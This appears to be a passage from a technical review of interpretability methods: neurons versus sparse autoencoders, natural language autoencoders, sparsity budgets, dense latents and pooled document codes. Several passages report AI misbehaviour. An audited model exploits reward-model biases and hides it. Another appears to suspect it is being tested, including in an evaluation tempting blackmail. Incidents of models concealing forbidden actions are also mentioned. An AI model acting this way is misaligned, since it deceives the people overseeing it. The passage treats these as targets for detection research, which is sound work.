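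These percentages depend on what counts as related. Someone who already knows that two things share a neuron can often think of a link between them, and a V shape is a fairly loose one. A blind test would help, in which raters try to tell pairs of meanings from the same neuron apart from pairs taken from different neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence, because it shows whether each new meaning grew out of an earlier one.

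Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

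### How sparse are the neurons?

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the model's router activates a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the rest off. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 percent.

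A small percentage change in loss can represent a lot of training compute. For example, if doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3 percent, a 2.9 percent increase undoes about one doubling. SAEs looked worse on this scale in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), which estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made the model's predictions only about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

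But these tests aren't equivalent. An SAE in the residual stream replaces the whole vector, including what earlier layers contributed, while the Goodfire test changes only what the experts add. The Goodfire test also keeps 320 neurons per layer, whereas many SAEs have 50 or 100 active latents. A direct comparison would require training a dictionary on the same MLP outputs, with the same number of active entries, and using it in all the same layers.

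The 92.2 percent also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which is on for every token and which the Goodfire test left unchanged, as inneratom-ai points out. Counting those neurons, the test kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Choosing the strongest neurons from all layers together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6. Larger models therefore need a smaller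 share of their neurons for each token, but a complete account of one token has to cover more neurons.

In mixture-of-experts models, routing may partly explain why neurons look clean, because a neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will seem to specialise in chemistry. To test this, inneratom-ai ignored the router's choices in two such models and grouped the tokens by k-means instead. The neurons seemed nearly as selective within these groups. Nobody has run this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

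### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the strong activations make sense. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than looking only at which texts activate it. They then grouped the neuron's activations into modes, each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

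AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The descriptions did well on three tests:

- **Detection:** a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using the predictions in place of the real values repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
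- **Synthesis:** the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent score has the same weakness as detection scores for SAEs, because random text contains few near misses. It also isn't comparable with the 84 percent Chanin found for an SAE, because the two tests used different mixtures of texts. Simulation is a harder test, since it checks whether the predicted activations work in the model in place of the neuron's real ones. SAE latents would presumably also score better if the same agents wrote their descriptions.

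*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that the results may depend on the texts used. It argues that the tests should include gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

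Some of the 2023 pessimism about neurons may have come from describing only their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when a text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that mixed two unrelated features would add both whenever it was active. The low rate is therefore evidence against superposition among neurons.

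*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* selects neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons therefore seem to be a serious baseline for SAEs, especially since they are already part of the model.

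### Descriptions in place of numbers

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also rebuilds activation vectors, but its code is a short English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation vector. The vector $x$ itself, suitably scaled, takes the place of one token in the prompt.
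2. The verbalizer writes a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where $x$ came from, reads $t$ without seeing $x$.
4. A final linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of $x$.

Training minimises the average squared error, $E\,\|x - \mathrm{AR}(t)\|^2$, where $\mathrm{AR}(t)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $x$ from the description $t$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the error can't be differentiated through discrete words. This makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

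This loss does not require readable English, and some early runs began producing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and writes what a language model might be thinking about at its end. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation vector, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during reinforcement learning also helps keep the text readable.

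To check whether the two copies had developed a private code in the wording, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What the descriptions found

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began its answer, and often before any plausible clue in the prompt. They also suggested that the model took the user to be a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

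Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, changed related words to match, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

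The most direct comparison with SAEs was Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on artificial documents about an invented research paper on the biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. It exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of this behavior. With an NLA, agents could succeed without access to the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help. The SAEs had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

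The NLA had an advantage, however. The researchers trained both tools on general text that didn't include the artificial documents, but the NLA's two copies started from the altered model, which had already learned from those documents, while the SAE started with no information from them. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the altered model's own data.

### What the descriptions get wrong

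NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

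Claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check than claims about the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched NLA descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never voiced a suspicion. They appeared in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. But in an evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

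A deeper problem is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might recognise the topic from the activation vector and infer the rest. An SAE's encoder does little more than a matrix multiplication, so it has less capacity to invent details. SAEs also take far less compute to run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

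### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason to inspect activations is the growing number of incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

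Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both decisions were based on what would be useful soon. They are weak evidence on whether features lie in superposition, because a tool can help with safety work either way.

### A comparison on equal terms

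To find out which method is best, researchers would have to compare neurons, SAE latents and written descriptions on the same model and behaviour, using the same number of bits for each. The lengths currently differ a lot. If each activation strength takes 7 bits, listing 320 of 4,096 neurons with their strengths takes about 3,900 bits for one layer, not counting the choice of experts. An SAE code with 100 active latents out of 131,072 takes about 1,900 bits. A 500-token description takes about 1,500 bits, assuming a good language model could compress it to 3 bits per token.

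Gemma 3 27B would be a practical choice, because Google has published SAEs for the Gemma 3 models and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have trained an NLA on this one. The test could go as follows:

1. Train a hidden behaviour with a known cause into the model.
2. Prepare the SAE and the NLA with the same data and compute, and start both from the unaltered model.
3. Give the same auditor each kind of description in turn, with the same number of bits per token.
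4. Ask the auditor to name the cause, predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, and predict the effect of changing part of the description.

The test would also need controls. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks, and argue for testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. One auditor should therefore see only the prompts and answers, and another should get descriptions of activations from unrelated texts.

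The SAE should need far fewer bits than the neurons to reach the same accuracy if features lie in superposition, but not many fewer if neurons already correspond to features. If the NLA does well only where the auditor could have guessed the cause from the prompts and answers, its descriptions probably come more from the verbalizer's guesses than from the activations.

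## How many features are active, and why does the number vary between tokens?

The L0 that researchers report for an SAE is usually the number of active latents averaged over many tokens, and the count for a single token can be far from that average. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) counted the active latents on each token for one SAE and got numbers from 1 to more than 80.

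The peak at the low end came from the marker that opens every text. Nothing comes before this marker, so its activation vector is always the same, and a single latent can reconstruct it. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports a similar peak for GPT-2 small, though the SAE there used about ten latents on the marker.

Ordinary tokens probably also differ in how many directions they need. The word "and" in a shopping list may need fewer than a technical term in a legal argument. If both get 32 latents, some of the latents on "and" reduce its error only slightly, while extra latents on the technical term would have reduced its error much more.

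Even TopK SAEs, which are supposed to have exactly $k$ active latents on every token, can have fewer. Many of them apply a ReLU after the selection, and when $k$ is large there may be fewer than $k$ positive pre-activations. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) found that a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with $k = 640$ often had fewer than 640 active latents.

### Four ways to share a budget

Ayonrinde treats the choice of active latents as an allocation problem. Picture a table of pre-activations with one row per token and one column per latent, and a budget for the number of cells to keep. The rules differ in what they limit:

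- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest values in each row.
- **Mutual Choice** keeps the largest values in the whole table, wherever they are. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at about the same time, is essentially the same rule. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values.
- **Feature Choice** keeps the largest values in each column, so it fixes the number of tokens per latent.
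- **JumpReLU** has no budget. It keeps every value above the learned threshold for its column.

Here is a table for two tokens and four latents:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy token | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hard token | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

With a total budget of four, the rules keep the following latents. The JumpReLU thresholds are made up so that four values pass. For simplicity, we assume that the four directions are perpendicular and that the pre-activations are the true strengths, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values.

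| Rule | Easy token | Hard token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 6.32 |
| BatchTopK or Mutual Choice | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.37 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 2, 1, 2.6 and 0.5 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 6.77 |
| Feature Choice, one token per latent | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 10.01 |

TopK keeps latent 2 on the easy token, which reduces squared error by 0.81, and drops latent 3 on the hard token, which increases it by 5.76. BatchTopK drops latent 2 and keeps latent 3, so its total error is lower. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of a penalty for each active latent, which is separate for every token in TopK and the same across the whole batch in BatchTopK.

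BatchTopK is bound to win under these assumptions, because they make keeping the largest values the best possible choice. In practice, directions overlap, so a large pre-activation may be partly interference. Ayonrinde uses the term "monotonic importance heuristic" for the assumption that larger values matter more, and warns that a weak activation can still be critical in some contexts. JumpReLU relies less on this heuristic because it doesn't compare latents with each other. The made-up thresholds would make sense if interference often pushed latent 3 up to 2.4, while latent 4 stayed near zero unless its feature was present.

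Under BatchTopK, a token with a longer activation vector also gets more latents, even if it has no more features, because doubling the vector roughly doubles its pre-activations. Ayonrinde removed this effect by rescaling all activation vectors to the same length.

Feature Choice looks bad in the example partly because two tokens are too few. In a batch of 1,536 tokens, the size Ayonrinde used, a latent can be active on several tokens, and common latents can have larger quotas than rare ones. Ayonrinde set the quota of the $i$-th most common latent in proportion to

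$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ around 6.8 for GPT-2 small. This is a Zipf distribution, which also describes how often words occur in English, and it closely fitted the frequencies of latents in OpenAI's public SAEs. The most common latent gets about 129 times the quota of the thousandth. Giving all latents the same quota made the SAE considerably worse at preserving the language model's predictions.

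Feature Choice leaves no dead latents, since every latent has to be active somewhere in each batch. Some may still not be useful, because each latent must activate on its quota of tokens even if that doesn't improve the reconstruction. Ayonrinde used Feature Choice only to fine-tune SAEs already trained with Mutual Choice.

### Why BatchTopK needs a fixed threshold

Under BatchTopK, a token's code depends on the other tokens in the batch. If the hard token shared its batch with a token whose pre-activations were 6, 5, 4 and 3.5, those values would fill all four places, and the hard token would have no active latents. This is acceptable during training, but anyone reading a code wants the same token in the same text to always give the same code.

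Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold after training. They set the threshold to the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in a batch, averaged over a number of batches. In the example batch, this value is 2.4. It would vary a lot between batches of two tokens, but much less between batches of 4,096, the size they trained with. The result is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method.

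With a fixed threshold, the average L0 can miss its target. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors. The average number of active latents was 108 on CLIP, where the target was 100, and 302 on Gemma, where the target was 320.

### How much does sharing the budget help?

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better and preserved the language model's predictions better. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every $k$ but preserved predictions better only at $k = 16$. Ayonrinde found that Mutual Choice and Feature Choice preserved GPT-2's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity.

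The gain over TopK nearly vanished when Stępień and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B. These are their figures for explained variance:

| Target $k$ | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.874 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.920 |

BatchTopK used slightly fewer latents (about 76 on average at a target of 80), which is a small advantage. But TopK recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, even though the number of active features varied between inputs.

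### Predicting the budget

BatchTopK gives a token more latents when more of its pre-activations are high. Stępień and colleagues object that several high values may be redundant or noisy, so the variation in L0 is largely incidental. Their SoftSAE adds a small network that predicts $k$ for each input, up to twice the target average. Choosing the $k$ largest values gives no useful gradient for training, so most of training uses a soft version that multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $k$. A penalty discourages the average $k$ from exceeding the target. Latents with tiny weights can still carry information, so the last 10,000 training steps use ordinary TopK.

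The predictions look sensible on images. The predicted $k$ was low for a bird against a plain background and high for pictures with several objects or written words. Blurring parts of a complicated picture lowered its $k$ more than covering them with black rectangles did, perhaps because the rectangles add sharp edges.

On Gemma, however, SoftSAE reconstructed slightly worse than both TopK and BatchTopK at every target, and training took more than twice as long. If a fixed $k$ were a serious handicap on text, a well-predicted $k$ should have helped. SoftSAE reduced feature absorption at most targets (from 0.159 with TopK to 0.093 at a target of 80), but a Matryoshka SAE reduced it to 0.015. Some of SoftSAE's other good results come from the two concept-removal tests that Chanin recommends dropping.

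*AdaptiveK* bases the budget on the difficulty of the text. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 for complexity, considering things like vocabulary, syntax and specialist knowledge. They trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation vector of the passage's last token, and an S-shaped function turns the prediction into $k$. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. In an example from Pythia-160M, $k$ ranged from 103 for the simplest passages to 394 for the most complex. (The paper's main settings cap it at 320, so this example presumably used others.)

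Yao and colleagues report that their design has lower reconstruction error than seven others at equal sparsity. But they trained on only one vector per passage, or about 15 for each of the 16,384 latents, whereas Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens. The result also concerns differences between passages, and even a complex passage contains many easy tokens, possibly including the last one.

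### Crowding at the cutoff

A budget also affects how reliably a latent responds to its feature. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, took texts on which a latent was active and measured how often it stayed active on paraphrases. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, using three seeds for each combination. The "rare" latents here are those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs:

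| $k$ | Rare latents that stayed active | Inputs with a close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A cutoff is close when the last pre-activation kept and the first one dropped differ by less than 0.01. As $k$ grows, the cutoff moves down to where many small values lie close together, and a slight change in wording can reorder them. In the SAEs with the largest width and $k$, the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94.1 percent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest from it. Width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing a setting by error alone would have led to the least reliable one.

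TopK can switch off a latent whose own pre-activation hasn't changed. With $k = 2$, the hard token in the example keeps latents 1 and 2, at 3.0 and 2.8. If a paraphrase raises latent 3 from 2.4 to 2.9, latent 2 drops out, even though it is still at 2.8. With a fixed threshold of 2, it would stay on. Thresholds might therefore be more reliable, but Huang and colleagues tested only TopK, and a small drop in pre-activation can still switch off a latent that is just above a threshold.

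Some of the drop may have other causes. Raising $k$ makes latents active more often, so the rare group contains different latents at each setting. Huang and colleagues also note that some rare latents may track wording, which a paraphrase is supposed to change. They reduced the problem by adding a loss term during training that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the figure for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction.

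### Dense latents

Some latents are active on too many tokens to be called sparse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents active on over 10 percent of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They could result from a flaw in the training method, or they could represent features that are nearly always present in the language model.

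In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents (those active on more than 10 percent of tokens) reflect something in the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activation vectors. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. So dense latents do reflect something in the activations, though this test alone doesn't show that the language model uses it.

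Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is present for every token, like the token's position in its sentence, one latent of the pair is active on nearly every token.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, with an automatic test for each:

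| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | a topic in the current text | when steering changes the topic, it is the expected change over 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 0.2 of the encoder row lies in the ten weakest output directions |
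| Alphabet | first letter of the next token | 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share it |
| Meaningful word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word type predicts activity with a score above 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5) |
| Principal component | the main axis of variation | cosine above 0.75 |

Interventions provide the best evidence that some of these latents matter. Removing one pair of nullspace latents made the model's next-token predictions more confident. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales the activation vector before the output, which suggests that the model uses the pair's direction to adjust its confidence through the rescaling.

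The meaning of context-binding latents seems to change from text to text. A pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such a pair pushed the model towards whichever topic the latent had marked earlier in the same text. Given examples from other texts instead, the judge usually couldn't match the result to the correct latent. A fixed description can't capture a latent like this, so a low interpretability score doesn't mean that the latent is useless.

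The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and the principal-component latents have no clear meaning. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unclassified latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Sparsity also does little to favor one set of axes over another in a subspace where nearly everything is active. That would explain why SAEs with different seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it, as *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports.

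Penalizing frequent latents, as Google did for Gemma Scope 2, could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a less accurate description of the model. A commenter on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that frequent latents may be axes of a dense subspace, which the penalty could split into rarer latents.

Results from other kinds of model are mixed on whether a latent's interpretability is related to how often it is active. In an SAE for a protein-structure model, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency group. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between frequency and interpretability, although some of the clearest latents were very rarely active. For example,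 a latent for a raised diaphragm was active on 159 of 500,000 samples.

Dense latents make up a small part of the dictionary but a larger part of each code. Sun and colleagues' figures for layer 25 imply about 105 dense latents out of roughly 16,000. Each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so they add at least ten active latents to the average code. For this reason, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report on deprioritising SAE research, weight interpretability scores by how often each latent is active. For example, an SAE might have 990 clear latents, each active on 0.1 percent of tokens, and ten unclear latents, each active on 30 percent. Its unweighted score would be 99 percent clear, even though about three quarters of the active latents on a typical token would be unclear.

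## How does a document of any length become one sparse vector?

An SAE encodes each token separately, so a text of $T$ tokens gives $T$ codes with $m$ entries each. To compare or search whole texts, researchers pool these codes into one vector by combining the $T$ values of each latent into a single number. The pooled vector has $m$ entries for a text of any length, but longer texts usually have more non-zero entries.

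### Four pooling rules

Take a text of three tokens and an SAE with four latents, A to D. The last four rows give the pooled vector under each of the common rules:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Maximum** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Sum** | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| **Presence** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

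Each token has two active latents, but the text has four under all four rules, because a pooled value is above zero exactly when at least one token activates the latent. The rules differ in how they treat strength and repetition. If the same three codes were repeated, the sum would double and the other three vectors wouldn't change. (In a real model, the second copy would get slightly different activation vectors, because the first copy is part of its context.) A short remark in a long document almost disappears from the mean, because the mean divides by the number of tokens. If three tokens that don't activate A followed the original three, the mean of A would fall from 2 to 1, while its maximum, sum and presence would stay the same.

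The mean has one useful algebraic property. Many embedding models simply average the token vectors. If each token vector is $Dz_t$, the average of the vectors is $D\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the codes. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, use this to divide a sentence embedding $s$ among its dictionary directions. The contribution of direction $v_k$ is

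$$a_k = \bar z_k \,(v_k \cdot s)$$

and the contributions add up to the squared length of $s$, because $s$ is the sum of the terms $\bar z_k v_k$. Their dictionary isn't an ordinary SAE, since they trained it with grammatical labels, but the algebra holds for any linear decoder. With an SAE, the result is off by the average reconstruction error and the decoder's bias.

Tehenan and colleagues also point out that the mean doesn't show how a latent's activation is distributed across tokens. Latent A has the values 3, 2 and 1, so its mean is 2. A latent with the value 6 on one token and zero on the other two has the same mean. Their sums are also equal, but their maximums differ.

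Maximum pooling of sparse token codes is older than its use with SAEs. *Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Representations with Binarization for Efficient Text Retrieval* (2021) applied it to codes computed from BERT, an early Google language model, and argued that the codes hardly interfere with each other because their non-zero entries rarely coincide. This is plausible for a few tokens, because two random codes with 121 active latents out of 65,536 share only about 0.2 latents on average. But by the hundredth token, about 20 of that token's 121 active latents would already have been active for earlier tokens.

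*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps only the $N$ largest values of each token before summing over tokens. In the example, $N = 1$ gives A3, C4 and D2. Latent B disappears, and A drops from 6 to 3 because it was the strongest latent on only one token.

### How the number of active latents grows

Suppose latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of all tokens, and that tokens are independent of each other. The latent is inactive on one token with probability $1 - p_i$, and on all $T$ tokens with probability $(1 - p_i)^T$. The expected number of latents that are active somewhere in the text is therefore

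$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[\,1 - (1 - p_i)^T\,\right]$$

For a width of 65,536 with 121 active latents per token, equal frequencies would make every $p_i$ about 0.0018. The count then grows almost in proportion to length at first and levels off as it approaches the width. The last column of this table uses uneven frequencies instead, following a Zipf curve with the constants that Ayonrinde chose for GPT-2 small:

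| Tokens | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 121 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 890 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 55,000 | 28,000 |

(The Zipf curve would put six latents above a frequency of 1, so the calculation treats them as active on every token.)

Uneven frequencies lower the number of distinct latents active in a text, because a common latent is often active on several tokens but counted only once. With two latents and a text of two tokens, the expected count is 1.5 if each latent is active on half of tokens. If one is active on 90 percent of tokens and the other on 10 percent, the expected count falls to 1.18, even though each token still has one active latent on average.

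Recurring topics lower the count for the same reason. If a latent for archaeology is active on one token in 1,000, and those tokens are scattered at random, about 9.5 percent of 100-token texts will contain at least one. But if they all fall in the one text in 100 that is about archaeology, where the latent is active on a tenth of the tokens, only 1 percent of texts will contain any. Such clustering is common in language, so real counts should be well below even the Zipf column.

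The width and L0 in the table match those of the SAE used to produce the document vectors discussed next, from texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. If all latents were equally frequent and activated independently across tokens, a 2,000-token text would activate about 64,000 of the 65,536 latents, so any two texts of that length would have nearly identical presence vectors.

### Labelling a whole collection at once

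Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use pooled codes to study collections of text rather than the model that processes them. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, compute the SAE's code for every token at layer 50, and take each latent's maximum across tokens. Of the 65,536 latents, 61,521 have a written description, so the result is a list of labels with strengths. The text can come from any source, including other companies' models. They chose the maximum to measure the greatest extent to which a property occurs in a text, but they didn't examine the alternatives thoroughly.

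To compare two collections, they reduce the vectors to presence and count the share of texts in which each latent occurs. The latents with the largest differences become candidates. The full procedure is:

1. Take up to 200 latents whose share differs most, ignoring differences below 3 percentage points.
2. Have a language model write a new description for each, based on texts from the collections.
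3. Have it condense these into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this response asks for more context".
4. Have a judge model check every hypothesis on every text.

The last step matters because latents often have misleading descriptions. In one test, Jiang and colleagues compared ten models' answers to 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 51 points more often than the next-highest model. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated on coding problems, it explicitly stated the aim of the problem 23 points more often than it did without the message.

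The alternative is to have a language model read the answers in pairs and list the differences. This used about two to eight times as many tokens and found smaller differences on average. But where the right answer was known, the SAE wasn't clearly better. On film descriptions sorted by genre, the SAE's top latents scored 0.75 out of 1 for similarity to the true genre, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5's one-sentence answer. On texts rewritten in different tones, the SAE scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78.

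Whether a latent appears in a text also depends on the text's length, and the share of texts containing it doesn't correct for this. If a latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active on each token, independently of the others, it appears in about 10 percent of 100-token answers and 39 percent of 500-token answers. Nearly every latent will therefore seem more common in a model that writes five times as much. The judge can confirm that the longer answers contain more tables or disclaimers, but not that the model uses them at a higher rate per token.

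### Finding properties that occur together

The same presence vectors can reveal unexpected correlations. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly two latents go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i, j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i, j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of texts containing latent $i$, and $P(i, j)$ is the share containing both latents. The value is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only occur together. If each latent occurs in 20 of 1,000 texts and 10 texts contain both, the value is 0.70. Most pairs with a high value, such as "dog" and "pet", are uninteresting, so the method keeps only pairs whose descriptions have little in common.

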